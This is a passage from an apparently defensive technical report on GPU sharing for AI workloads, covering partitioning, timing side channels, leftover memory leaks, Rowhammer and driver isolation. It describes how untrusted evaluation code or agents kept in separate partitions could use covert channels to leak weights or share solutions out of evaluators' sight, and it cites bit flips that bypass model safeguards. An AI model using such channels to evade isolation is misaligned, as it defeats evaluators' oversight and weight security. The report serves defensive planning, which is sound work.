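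- **Power and cooling.** Scaleway ran a monitoring tool inside three partitions of one H100, and each readout showed the temperature, power draw and 350 W limit of the whole card. Heavy work in one partition could push the card to its limit and slow the others. A tenant that can read the card's power draw may also be able to tell when its neighbours are busy.
- **The driver and kernel.** Containers on one host still share both, so a flaw in either could let an attacker get around the hardware partitions.
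- **Resets.** Resetting the GPU removes every partition and stops all the tenants, as it does under time slicing.

### AMD's core partitioning

AMD's MI300X has a different chip design. It has eight compute dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, each with its own compute units, L2 cache and engines for moving data. In the ordinary mode, SPX, all eight work as one GPU. In Core Partitioned X-celerator mode (CPX), each die appears to the operating system as an independent GPU, according to AMD's *GPU partitioning*.

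The compute dies sit on four base dies. According to AMD, each base die serves two compute dies and two stacks of memory, and contains the memory controllers, the host connection and the links to other GPUs. Two CPX partitions therefore share a base die, whereas MIG assigns memory controllers to individual partitions.

AMD has a separate setting for dividing the memory. AMD's *Quick Start Guide to Partitioning MI300X GPUs* pairs CPX with a mode called NPS4, which divides the memory into four regions:

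192 GB ÷ 4 regions = 48 GB per region

8 partitions ÷ 4 regions = 2 partitions per region

An even split gives each partition 24 GB of memory, more than twice that of the smallest partition on an 80 GB H100. CPX divides the compute dies evenly and leaves none unassigned, but it can't mix partition sizes like the 3g and 2g in the H100 example.

AMD says partitioning suits "multi-tenant deployments and workload isolation". Physically separate L2 caches should prevent one partition from pushing another's data out of cache, but two partitions could still affect each other through the base die they share. Gu and colleagues reported their MIG findings to AMD because the designs are similar, but had no AMD GPU to test CPX on.

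### Measurements of interference

Gu and colleagues tested MIG's cache isolation on an H100. They ran a simple counting program, which needs almost no data from memory, in one partition while programs in another repeatedly read, wrote and updated data in the L2 cache. If these programs affected the first partition's cache, NVIDIA's performance profiler should have recorded extra cache requests for the counting program.

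It recorded no observable change, even when the neighbour's requests missed the cache and went on to GPU memory. In a separate test, the researchers confirmed that one partition couldn't push another's data out of the cache. Both results support NVIDIA's account of how the cache is divided.

Other activity did cross the boundary. The profiler recorded many more cache requests when the neighbour started new GPU tasks, created or ended a GPU context, or used certain commands to free, copy or fill memory. Ordinary AI programs constantly start new GPU tasks, so this interference would be common.

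These tests counted cache requests and did not measure how much work a job lost. In NVIDIA's speech-model comparison, MIG had higher throughput than time slicing, but an operator that has promised customers fast answers should measure its own response times while a neighbouring partition draws a lot of power and moves data over the host link.

### What NVIDIA claims about security

NVIDIA makes several claims about MIG that experiments can test:

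| NVIDIA's claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| "MIG ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients" | Any measurable effect of one partition's work on another's |
| Throughput and latency stay predictable when neighbours overload their own caches and memory channels | A job that slows down under those conditions |
| A failure in one partition doesn't affect applications in the others | A program crash that stops work in another partition |
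| Confidential computing mitigates cache attacks | A program that learns about another partition's work through the L2 cache |

The claim about clients is the broadest, and even a tiny delay would contradict a literal reading of it. The claim about throughput covers only competition for the cache and memory, so a job slowing down because the card reached its power limit wouldn't contradict it.

Gu and colleagues attribute the claim about cache attacks to an NVIDIA white paper on confidential computing. The reasoning is sound for the best-known type of attack, in which a spying program fills part of a cache and then checks which of its data another program has pushed out. Under MIG, the two programs share no cache slices, so the spying program has nothing to observe. But dividing the cache stops only attacks that depend on one program pushing out another's data, and Gu and colleagues found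 a timing leak that doesn't depend on this.

They tested MIG without confidential computing, because NVIDIA hadn't yet released a driver that combined the two. Their attack therefore contradicts the claim that dividing the cache is enough to stop cache attacks, but they didn't test the full configuration that NVIDIA made the claim about.

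## Timing leaks between hardware partitions

MIG gives each partition its own cache and memory, but the partitions can still delay each other slightly through the hardware they share. These delays can serve as side channels or covert channels.

The attacks in this section reveal when another partition is busy and for how long, without reading its memory. This timing is sometimes enough to identify the program running there.

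### The link to the host

Early attacks on MIG used hardware that partitions shared on A100-generation GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe one that identified a neighbouring partition's neural network through a shared cache of recent memory-address lookups. The attack worked only while the neighbour was loading its model, and NVIDIA says H100-generation GPUs close the leak.

In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the PCIe link between the GPU and its host. They divided an A100 into seven partitions and timed a copy from host memory into one while up to six others also made copies. The copy time rose roughly in proportion to the number of partitions using the link.

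Two cooperating programs could use these delays to send 6,800 bits per second, with 3.3% of the bits wrong. At 93 bits per second, the error rate was still 2.2%.

The researchers also tried to identify which of 12 language models a neighbour was running. They ran each model 60 times, recorded the traffic on the link and trained a classifier on the recordings. The classifier was right 93.75% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. The attack needed no administrator rights, because an NVIDIA monitoring function reports the link's traffic to ordinary users.

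This attack worked because the neighbour kept some of its model's weights in host memory and moved them to the GPU as needed. If a whole model fits in its partition, little data crosses the link during inference. The 12 models included BERT and GPT-2, which are small enough to fit in a 10 GB partition, so an operator would normally have no reason to keep any of their weights in host memory.

Giving each partition a fixed share of the link would close the leak. But with seven equal shares, a job could take up to seven times as long to load a model as it would with the whole link to itself. Miao and colleagues suggest that controlling the traffic more flexibly might slow jobs less, though they didn't test it. They reported the leak to NVIDIA in February 2024, and NVIDIA acknowledged receiving the report.

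### Memory barriers on the H100

The attack in *Behind Bars* works even when the whole model stays in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues traced almost all the extra cache requests they saw between partitions to memory barriers, which make a program finish earlier memory operations before it begins later ones. Starting a GPU task on the H100 triggers barriers, and the researchers believe each one causes activity in every partition's cache.

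When one partition started tasks continuously, a particular type of memory read in another partition took only 0.7% longer on average, but the delay was steady enough to detect. Language models cause this delay constantly because they start so many tasks. A single run of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo started about 19,000.

**Identifying the model.** The researchers chose 20 small language models and made 300 three-second recordings of each, using varied prompts. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the recordings and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every recording had been tested. The average F1 score was 94.28%, while random guessing would be right 5% of the time. As in the time-slicing attack on image-recognition models, the attacker needs recordings of every candidate model, and an outsider would have none of an unreleased one.

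**Estimating the length of an answer.** A language model reads the whole prompt at once and then writes its answer one token at a time, so each extra token adds to the writing time. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the researchers found the exact length 97.4% of the time.

Estimating the length of a prompt was less precise, because a longer prompt adds relatively little time. The researchers could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with more than 90% accuracy. Another model, Llama 3.2 1B, processes prompts so quickly that their lengths are very hard to estimate.

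Prompt and answer lengths can hint at what a customer is doing. For example, a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary but doesn't reveal what the text is about.

In one experiment, the timing did depend on the prompt's content. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends different tokens through different parts of its network. The researchers chose 20 prompts of equal length that used these parts differently, and a classifier told them apart with an F1 score of 99%. Because of that selection, the result doesn't show that an attacker could recognize an arbitrary prompt. It matters more for evaluations, which often reuse a fixed list of questions, because a neighbour with timing recordings of those questions might be able to tell which one was running.

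The length estimates also assume that the model handles one request at a time. Busy production servers process many requests together, so an attacker could see several answers finish but couldn't reliably match each length to a prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that lightly used models are the most likely to run under MIG, so single requests are a realistic case.

Noise from other tenants slows the covert channel. After allowing for errors, it carried up to 1,570 bits per second when only two programs were on the GPU, but 770 when two more programs were each starting 3,000 tasks per second.

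#### Other GPUs and possible defences

The H200 gave results consistent with the H100's. On the older A100 and A30, cooperating programs could still communicate, but the attacks on language models failed because starting a task didn't trigger barriers. Programs that frequently copy data in GPU memory might still be exposed on these chips. Changing the driver or NVIDIA's programming software made no difference on either generation.

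One partition normally can't remove another's data from the cache, but the researchers also found an exception. When a program closes its GPU context, usually as it exits, the GPU empties the cache of every partition. They consider this hard to exploit because it happens rarely. But an evaluation that runs many short GPU programs would empty the cache repeatedly, which could slow a production model in another partition. The researchers didn't measure this effect.

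They propose two defences that a tenant could use:

- **Add random barriers.** These would hide the real ones, but barriers slow memory operations much more within the partition that issues them. A tenant with two partitions could issue them from the second, at the cost of that partition's capacity.
- **Combine short GPU tasks into longer ones.** This would give the attacker less to observe, but it takes a lot of engineering, especially for programs that depend on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

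Gu and colleagues told NVIDIA about the leak on June 30, 2025. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential for three months and gave them no details of any fix for the H100's generation. It said newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which makes the signal harder to separate from noise. The researchers report no test on a Blackwell GPU, so only NVIDIA's statement supports that claim. AMD investigated its own GPUs and said it planned to advise customers to follow existing side-channel guidance.

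### Page migration on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a 72-core Arm processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. A fast link lets GPU programs use the host's memory directly, which helps when a job's data don't fit on the GPU. The system also moves frequently used data closer:

1. Counters on the GPU record how often GPU programs access each 2 MB region of host memory.
2. When a counter reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver.
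3. The driver moves the 64 KB block that the program used most recently into GPU memory.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that MIG does not divide the counters or the driver's handling of these requests. All partitions share the same 256 counters. If one tenant's activity takes over a counter that another tenant was using, the other tenant's count restarts and its data move later. A busy driver also delays the move.

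Cooperating programs in different partitions used the counters to send about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A faster version reached 15,500 bits per second with an error rate of about 5%. A channel that used delays in the driver carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also used both leaks to spy on tenants that weren't cooperating:

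| What the attacker tried to learn | Source of the leak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 computing programs was running | Counters | About 94% correct |
| Which of 25 sample GPU programs was running | Driver delays | F1 score of 94% |
| Which of 25 ordinary processor benchmarks was running | Driver delays | F1 score of 89% |
| Which of 20 language models was running | Driver delays | F1 score of 94% |
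| How many tokens a model had processed | Driver delays | Average error of 4.6 tokens |

The result for the ten computing programs depended on the researchers modifying them to keep their data in host memory, because the counters don't track data that a program keeps on the GPU. The attack would therefore miss many ordinary AI jobs, but it could affect models whose working data spill into host memory.

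The processor benchmarks didn't use the GPU. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks' memory activity delayed the driver by keeping a lock busy. But the lock they describe protects the memory of a single process, so it doesn't fully explain how one tenant could delay another.

The language models were the same 20 that Gu and colleagues tested. To see whether the attack worked on someone else's machine, the researchers trained a classifier on CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a GH200 from the cloud provider Lambda. Accuracy fell to 72%, far above the 5% expected from guessing. This version relied on the burst of activity while a model loads, so a server that loads its model once and runs for weeks would rarely expose that burst.

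The token estimate has a similar limitation. The researchers ran 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a model with about one billion parameters. The attack estimated the combined length of each prompt and answer, which ranged from 23 to 146 tokens, from when the program shut down after answering. A production server keeps running between answers and wouldn't give this signal, but an evaluation that starts a new program for each question might. The test recordings also seem to have come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings, so the error could be larger for new prompts.

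#### One driver for every tenant

The tenants in these experiments ran in containers that shared one GPU driver. NVIDIA's vGPU software can give each virtual machine its own driver, but it doesn't support Arm processors. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, a container with its own MIG partition is therefore the strongest separation available to GH200 tenants. The driver results may not apply to an H100 server that gives each tenant a virtual machine.

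Separate drivers might not remove the delays entirely, because the drivers still share software on the host. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that *MIGraine* (2026), by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, demonstrated a related leak between MIG partitions, even when each partition belonged to a separate vGPU. That leak uses page faults, which occur when a program needs data that the system must first make available in memory.

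Separate drivers also wouldn't divide the counters, which are part of the chip. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recommend giving each partition its own group of counters and isolating the driver's work for each partition. Both changes would have to come mainly from NVIDIA. Until then, an operator could watch for suspicious activity, but existing detectors rely on performance counters that MIG separates by partition. A detector in one partition would probably miss an attacker in another, so the operator would have to monitor the whole GPU from the host.

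#### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said they aren't a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips.

The first reason is largely right about side channels. The researchers describe most of their results as coarse identification of programs. They argue that an attacker could refine the method to estimate, within 5%, how often a neighbour had accessed a region of memory, but they report no experiment showing this. Coarseness is less reassuring for covert channels, because the sender can encode any data it can read.

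On the second point, the researchers answer that their attack doesn't need tenants to share the physical link, because the delays come from the counters and the driver. They add that tenants on different GH200s could affect each other through the driver without a common link, but they give no measurements of this.

NVIDIA may have meant that operators shouldn't put tenants who distrust each other on one GH200. Keeping them apart would avoid the leak, but operators would then be giving up MIG as a boundary between such tenants on this chip.

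### What a covert channel could carry

At 8,500 bits per second, the size of a secret makes an enormous difference:

256-bit encryption key: 256 ÷ 8,500 ≈ 0.03 seconds

1 TB of weights: 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8,500 ≈ 941 million seconds ≈ 30 years

These figures do not account for errors. They also apply only to a cooperating sender that can already read the secret, because a covert channel gives the sender no new access.

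With 1.5% errors, a 256-bit key would arrive with about four wrong bits, which would make it useless. The sender can add extra bits that let the receiver correct the errors, but this lowers the useful rate. If *R* is the raw rate and *e* is the share of bits that arrive flipped, the highest useful rate is:

C = R × (1 − H(e))

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For the counter channel, H(0.015) is about 0.11, so the useful rate is about 7,500 bits per second. The PCIe rate in the table includes the same correction. Gu and colleagues had already corrected their figure.

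| Channel | GPU | Useful bits per second | 256-bit key | 1 GB of weights | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory barriers (Gu and colleagues) | H100 | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 59 days | 161 years |
| PCIe link (Miao and colleagues) | A100 | 5,400 | 0.05 seconds | 17 days | 47 years |
| Migration counters (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | GH200 | 7,500 | 0.03 seconds | 12 days | 34 years |

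A very large model is therefore safe from these channels in practice. Smaller models are less safe, and they are the most likely to run under MIG. At one byte per parameter, a one-billion-parameter model is 1 GB and would take 12 days to send through the GH200's counters. A 30-billion-parameter model would take about a year.

An evaluator's fine-tuning code might have access to the weights. Even if the operator had blocked the job's network access, the code could pass data to a program in another partition that did have a connection. Network monitoring wouldn't detect this transfer.

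Short messages are a more immediate concern for evaluations. At 7,500 bits per second, or about 940 one-byte characters per second, two agents could share a 2,000-character solution in just over two seconds, even if the evaluator had put them in separate partitions to prevent communication. Both agents would need to be able to run their own GPU code. None of these papers tested whether an AI agent could set up such a channel by itself.

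### When to use separate GPUs

In the experiments, timing leaks from an uncooperative neighbour could reveal which known model it was running and the lengths of individual prompts and answers. The experiments didn't recover weights, passwords or the text of a conversation. Whether that justifies separate GPUs depends on who controls the code in each partition.

Two trusted jobs from one developer can usually share a GPU, since neither is designed to spy on the other. A service that handles confidential requests one at a time shouldn't share a GPU with outsiders' code if prompt or answer lengths would be sensitive. Two untrusted agents shouldn't share one if the evaluation assumes they can't communicate. An untrusted job that can read keys or weights shouldn't share one with a job that might cooperate by receiving that data and sending it over the network.

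Using separate GPUs does not always prevent timing leaks. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a covert channel between GPUs connected by NVLink that carried 70,590 bits per second with a 4.78% error rate. That is more than eight times the raw rate of the GH200's counter channel. With error correction, the NVLink channel could send 1 TB in about five years.

The experiments in *NVBleed* used a server with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. Both GPU models are much older than the H100. The side-channel attacks took place inside one virtual machine, so they apply most directly to a developer that runs several jobs in the same virtual machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that attacks that depend on filling a link to capacity are getting harder as links get faster. Even so, an operator separating untrusted jobs should make sure their GPUs do not share a direct link. Jobs that must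 not communicate at all are safer on different hosts, because two GPUs in one machine may still share a driver.

This separation can leave most of a GPU idle. The smallest partition on an 80 GB H100 uses 16 of its 132 compute units, so a job that fits in that partition would leave 88% of them unused if it had the whole GPU. Choosing the job's neighbours carefully would waste less capacity. For example, an untrusted evaluation could share the GPU with trusted batch jobs that handle nothing confidential. It could still observe their timing, but it would have no cooperating program to receive its messages.

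## Leftover data and flipped bits in GPU memory

Other flaws go further than timing leaks. Some GPUs let a program read data that an earlier program left behind. On some cards, a program can also change a neighbouring program's stored data without accessing it.

### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw in how GPUs from several makers handle local memory. This is the small, fast memory inside each compute unit, where programs keep data they are about to reuse. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) explains that the affected GPUs didn't clear this memory when one program's task ended and another's began, so the next program could read what was there.

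The researchers tested the leak on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card with about 5.5 MB of local memory in total. The victim was a chat program running a language model with seven billion parameters. Each of the model's 33 or so layers left new data behind:

5.5 MB × 33 layers ≈ 181 MB per query

A spying program could reconstruct most of the model's answers from the leftover data. It sometimes missed or repeated a word, or substituted a related one, such as "Facebook" for another company's name. The data also leaked between containers.

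The attack needed a copy of the model's weights. The spying program captured the 4 KB of data entering the last layer, but that layer's 128 MB of weights were too large to capture, so the researchers used the published weights. A neighbour without the weights of an unreleased model couldn't have decoded its answers this way. The researchers also replaced one calculation in the victim's software with a version that used local memory in a more typical way, so they didn't demonstrate the attack on the unmodified program.

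| Maker | Status in early 2024, according to Sorensen and Khlaaf |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 laptop still leaked |
| AMD | Still affected |
| Qualcomm | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Fix released in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Said their devices weren't affected |
| Intel | No leak in the researchers' tests |

AMD's list of affected products included data-center GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Graphics card flaw enables data theft in AMD, Apple, and Qualcomm chips*. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's response, a mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers (the compute units' smallest stores of data) between them. AMD's bulletin on a related leak, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, describes a mode in the same words and adds that it is off by default, so operators who rely on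 it have to check that it is on.

Main GPU memory has had the same problem. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* reports that the company's Linux drivers could let one program read data another had left in this memory, and that Linux kernel 6.10 contains a fix.

### Clearing memory and resetting the GPU

The remedy for leftover data is to overwrite it before another tenant can use the memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that one open-source driver for AMD GPUs cleared local memory as a separate task, so another program's task could run just before the clearing and read the data. To prevent this, the GPU has to treat the original task and the clearing as one step that nothing can interrupt.

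Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that clearing local memory slows programs down, but they don't measure by how much. The slowdown depends largely on how often the memory is cleared. If clearing it added one microsecond to each of the roughly 19,000 GPU tasks in a GPT-Neo run, the run would take 19 milliseconds longer. An operator can avoid most of this delay by clearing only when the GPU switches to a different tenant.

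Main memory is much larger, but GPUs can write to it very quickly. An H100 with 80 GB can move roughly 3,000 GB per second, so in the best case:

80 GB ÷ 3,000 GB per second ≈ 0.027 seconds

That is a small cost between jobs, though too much to pay at every 2 ms turn under time slicing.

Resetting the GPU restores a known state even in parts of the chip that programs can't overwrite. It may not erase main memory, so an operator who wants both needs to overwrite that memory as well. The main drawback of a reset is the time before the GPU is useful again. If resetting it and reloading a model take four minutes, a series of ten-minute evaluations with a reset after each loses 4 of every 14 minutes, or 29% of the GPU's time. With 24-hour jobs, the loss is 0.3%. Developers with many short evaluations can reduce the loss by grouping those that don't need protection from each other and resetting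 the GPU between groups.

Neither step removes copies of the weights in the host's ordinary memory, which the operator has to clear separately.

### How memory access can flip a neighbour's bits

Main GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times per second. Reading data opens the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called Rowhammer.

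Giving programs separate memory addresses doesn't stop Rowhammer, because the attacking program flips bits in nearby rows of memory by repeatedly accessing its own data. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory since 2014, and memory makers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Several attacks have bypassed these circuits.

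Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate GPU card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and caused eight flips across the four memory banks (blocks of rows) they tested. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 openings of a nearby row within one refresh period.

The researchers then tried four of these flips on five image-recognition models. Two flips ruined every model. One of them cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%, below the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. The other two flips changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

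The difference comes from how the models stored their weights. In the 16-bit format they used, most numbers have the form:

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M ÷ 1,024)

*E* is a five-bit exponent and *M* is a ten-bit fraction. Changing the top bit of *E* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and its effect far outweighs that of the weights around it. Both harmless flips were in *M*, where changing the lowest bit alters the weight by less than 0.1%.

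These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each with the flip in a different weight. But on average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The attack did little to models that used 32-bit numbers, since none of the flips landed on the top exponent bit. The attacker and the victim took turns on the card through time slicing, and the card's error correction was off.

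### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. ECC stores check bits with the data. When a program reads the data, the memory system recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones.

NVIDIA hasn't published the code it uses. From experiments on the A6000, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, infer that each 16 bytes of data has one byte of check bits. What happens next depends on how many bits flipped within those 16 bytes:

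- **One flip:** ECC corrects it, and the program continues.
- **Two flips:** ECC detects the error but can't correct it. On the A6000, every program on the GPU stops, and the operator has to reset the card.
- **Three or more flips:** ECC may mistake the pattern for a single flip, "correct" the wrong bit and report success.

One byte in 16 is 6.25%, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card. In *GPUHammer*'s tests, machine-learning programs also ran 3% to 10% slower with ECC on, and memory bandwidth fell by up to 12%. These modest losses are acceptable for a production model, especially because bits also flip without an attacker. *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*, a guide from the cloud provider Crusoe, lists manufacturing variation, electrical stress and cosmic rays among the causes.

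Some customers can't turn ECC on, however. *GPUThor* tested four cards, three of them rented from a cloud provider that didn't allow it.

### Attacks in 2026

In 2026, *GPUBreach*, *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) each used Rowhammer on the A6000 to change page tables, the records of which memory each program may use. A program that can change these records can read or alter anything in GPU memory, including another tenant's model weights. All three attacks also took control of the host.

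A host can use hardware called an IOMMU to limit which parts of its memory a GPU can reach. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* worked only with the IOMMU off, while *GPUBreach* worked with it on. ECC stopped all three attacks because the bit flips were too sparse for two to fall in the same 16 bytes.

*GPUThor*, from the University of Toronto group behind *GPUHammer*, produced far more flips:

| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | What the researchers achieved |
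|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Ruined image models |
| *GeForge* | 18 | Control of the host |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | Control of the host |
| *GDDRHammer* | 758 | Control of the host |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on |

*GPUThor* caused 377,552 bit flips per GB on the most vulnerable card, an RTX A5000. Across all four cards with ECC off, it caused two flips within the same 16 bytes in 387 places and three flips in two places.

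They then turned ECC on for the A6000, the only card on which they could. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it mishandled without reporting an error. The detected errors alone let an attacker crash the card about once an hour. If the machine takes 0.3 hours to return to service each time, the average Lin and colleagues cite for cloud GPUs, it is out of use for about 5.5 hours a day.

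The silent error also gave the researchers control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors could do the same only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 ms before it stops the programs. The attack shows that a single untrusted job can get past ECC and reach the host, so an evaluation that runs model-written code on such a card needs protection on the host as well. It took four days of preparation on a card that the attacker had to itself, so it doesn't show that a tenant could do the same while other tenants' jobs are running.

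OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, told its members that NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026 and now recommends using ECC together with an IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and choosing data-center products where security matters most. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem.

Monitoring can also miss errors. According to Lin and colleagues, the card's count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and a silent error doesn't trigger the repair process that would alert an administrator to a damaged row.

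### Data-center GPUs with stacked memory

Large AI models mostly run on GPUs such as the H100, whose high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked chips. None of these projects flipped a bit in HBM on a GPU. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100, and *GPUThor* found none on an A30. *GPUBreach* notes that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM.

HBM may still be vulnerable. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests of HBM2 chips outside a GPU, in which bits started to flip after about 20,000 row openings. In a GPU, built-in error correction may hide single flips, and the memory's own defences may block the patterns the researchers tried. *GPUThor* also found no flips on several newer cards with GDDR6, so HBM may not be the reason the A100 and A30 resisted. Neither project reported a test on an H100 or anything newer.

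When ECC detects an error, data-center GPUs from the A100 onward can usually stop the affected program and leave the others running. MIG's separate memory channels also keep different tenants' data out of neighbouring rows, and confidential computing does the same by assigning whole GPUs to one virtual machine. Both arrangements block the attack that *GPUHammer* describes, but *GPUHammer* didn't test whether other Rowhammer attacks could work under them.

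### What a flipped bit does to a model or a test

A flip in the weights affects every later request until the server loads a fresh copy, whereas a flip in temporary data, such as a half-finished answer, affects only one request. Operators will probably notice quickly if the model starts producing nonsense. Subtler damage is harder to spot because it would barely change a benchmark score, as with the harmless flips in *GPUHammer*.

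An attacker who can choose which bits to flip may do more than lower a model's accuracy. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports bypassing language models' safeguards with at most 25 targeted flips. That requires much more control than *GPUHammer* achieved.

Damaged weights can produce evaluation results that don't apply to the intact model. The damaged model could fail a test of dangerous abilities that the intact one would pass. Weakened safeguards could also cause failures in a red-team run that customers using the intact model would never see. If the same server handles evaluations and customer requests, the damage affects both.

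### Checksums and reloading

A checksum is a short value calculated from a larger set of data. If even one bit of the data changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. A developer can use checksums at three points:

1. When it saves the weights, it calculates a checksum and keeps it where other jobs can't change it.
2. When a server loads the file, it calculates the checksum again and compares the two.
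3. After loading, the server calculates a new checksum from the weights in GPU memory and repeats this at intervals.

Checking the weight file alone would miss a Rowhammer attack, which changes only the copy in memory. The server needs a new reference value after loading the weights because it may rearrange them or convert them to another number format.

Reading 80 GB takes at least 0.027 seconds on an H100. Even if the whole check took 100 times as long, running it once an hour would use less than 0.1% of the GPU's time. A flip could still affect up to an hour of answers before a check detected it.

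Evaluators can run the check before and after a test. If the values match, the weights were very probably intact throughout, because a flipped bit stays flipped until something rewrites it. If the values differ, evaluators should discard the result and repeat the test. The check doesn't cover temporary data, and an attacker who controls the host could fake the values.

Reloading the weights from a verified file repairs the damage but leaves the weak memory cells in place, so the neighbouring job suspected of flipping the bits could do it again. The operator should move that job to another machine before reloading the weights.

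## Virtual machines, containers and the GPU driver

The Rowhammer attacks of 2026 started with a job on the GPU and ended with control of the host machine. How much damage an attack of this kind can do depends partly on how the operator connects workloads to the GPU. There are four common ways:

- a container that uses the host's GPU driver
- a container behind a user-space kernel such as gVisor
- a virtual machine (VM) that holds a whole GPU, known as passthrough
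- a VM that holds a vGPU, a share of a physical GPU

Containers and virtual machines (VMs) differ mainly in where the GPU driver runs. A program normally uses a GPU by calling NVIDIA's libraries, which send requests to the driver. The driver runs inside an operating-system kernel, with the kernel's full privileges. It accepts many kinds of request, and a flaw in how it handles one of them could let a workload take over the host's kernel if the workload runs in a container, or the tenant's own kernel if it runs in a VM.

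### A container on the host's driver

This is the simplest method. According to Docker's *GPU access*, the operator installs NVIDIA's driver and its Container Toolkit on the host and adds one option to the command that starts the container. The container then gets its GPU in four steps:

1. The Toolkit, which runs on the host with high privileges, makes the GPU's device files and the driver's libraries available inside the container.
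2. The program in the container calls these libraries.
3. The libraries send requests through the host's kernel to the host's driver.
4. The driver passes the work to the GPU.

An operator who relies on this boundary has to trust the Toolkit, the host's kernel and the driver. A serious flaw in any of them can expose the host and all its other containers.

Containers on one host also have to use the same driver version. Red Hat gives the example of one tenant needing version 560 for new features while another needs version 550 for compatibility. Sharing a driver also makes security updates awkward, because the operator has to stop every GPU job on the machine to replace it.

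### A container behind gVisor

gVisor is an open-source program that does most of a kernel's work for a container. It runs in user space, which means that it is an ordinary process without a kernel's privileges. When a program in the container needs something from the operating system, it makes a system call, such as a request to open a file. gVisor handles these calls as follows:

1. The host's kernel redirects the call to gVisor.
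2. gVisor carries it out in its own code. If it needs help from the host, it makes a system call of its own.
3. A filter in the host's kernel blocks any call from gVisor that isn't on a short list, so an attacker who takes over gVisor still can't use most of the host's kernel.
4. If the call is a GPU request, gVisor copies its parameters and forwards it to the host's NVIDIA driver, provided that it supports that type of request.

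The fourth step is the weak point. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that gVisor blocks driver features it doesn't support but forwards the rest with very little checking, so attackers can still exploit flaws in those features. gVisor also doesn't check the memory areas that programs ask the GPU to use. Its developers tell users to keep the NVIDIA driver up to date whether or not they use gVisor.

gVisor still protects the host from many flaws in the Linux kernel itself, even when the container has a GPU. For a sandbox that has no GPU, the driver isn't a concern at all. gVisor (2026) describes how Tencent uses it for very large numbers of agent sandboxes, partly because it works with Docker and Kubernetes and spares Tencent from maintaining a separate kernel for each sandbox.

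### A virtual machine with its own GPU

Under passthrough, the host gives up the GPU and a VM takes it over:

1. The host disconnects the GPU from its own driver and connects it to VFIO, the part of Linux that hands devices to VMs.
2. The hypervisor sets up the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only this VM's memory.
3. The VM starts with its own kernel and its own NVIDIA driver.
4. Programs in the VM send their requests to that driver, which controls the GPU directly.

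Evaluation code that exploits a flaw in the NVIDIA driver can take over the VM's kernel. To reach the host, it must then get through the hypervisor or the IOMMU.

#### How the IOMMU limits a GPU

GPUs read and write the host's memory without going through its processors, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes DMA as by far the most critical issue in giving a device to a user. If nothing restricts this access, a VM could tell its GPU to copy data from anywhere in the host's memory, including another tenant's data.

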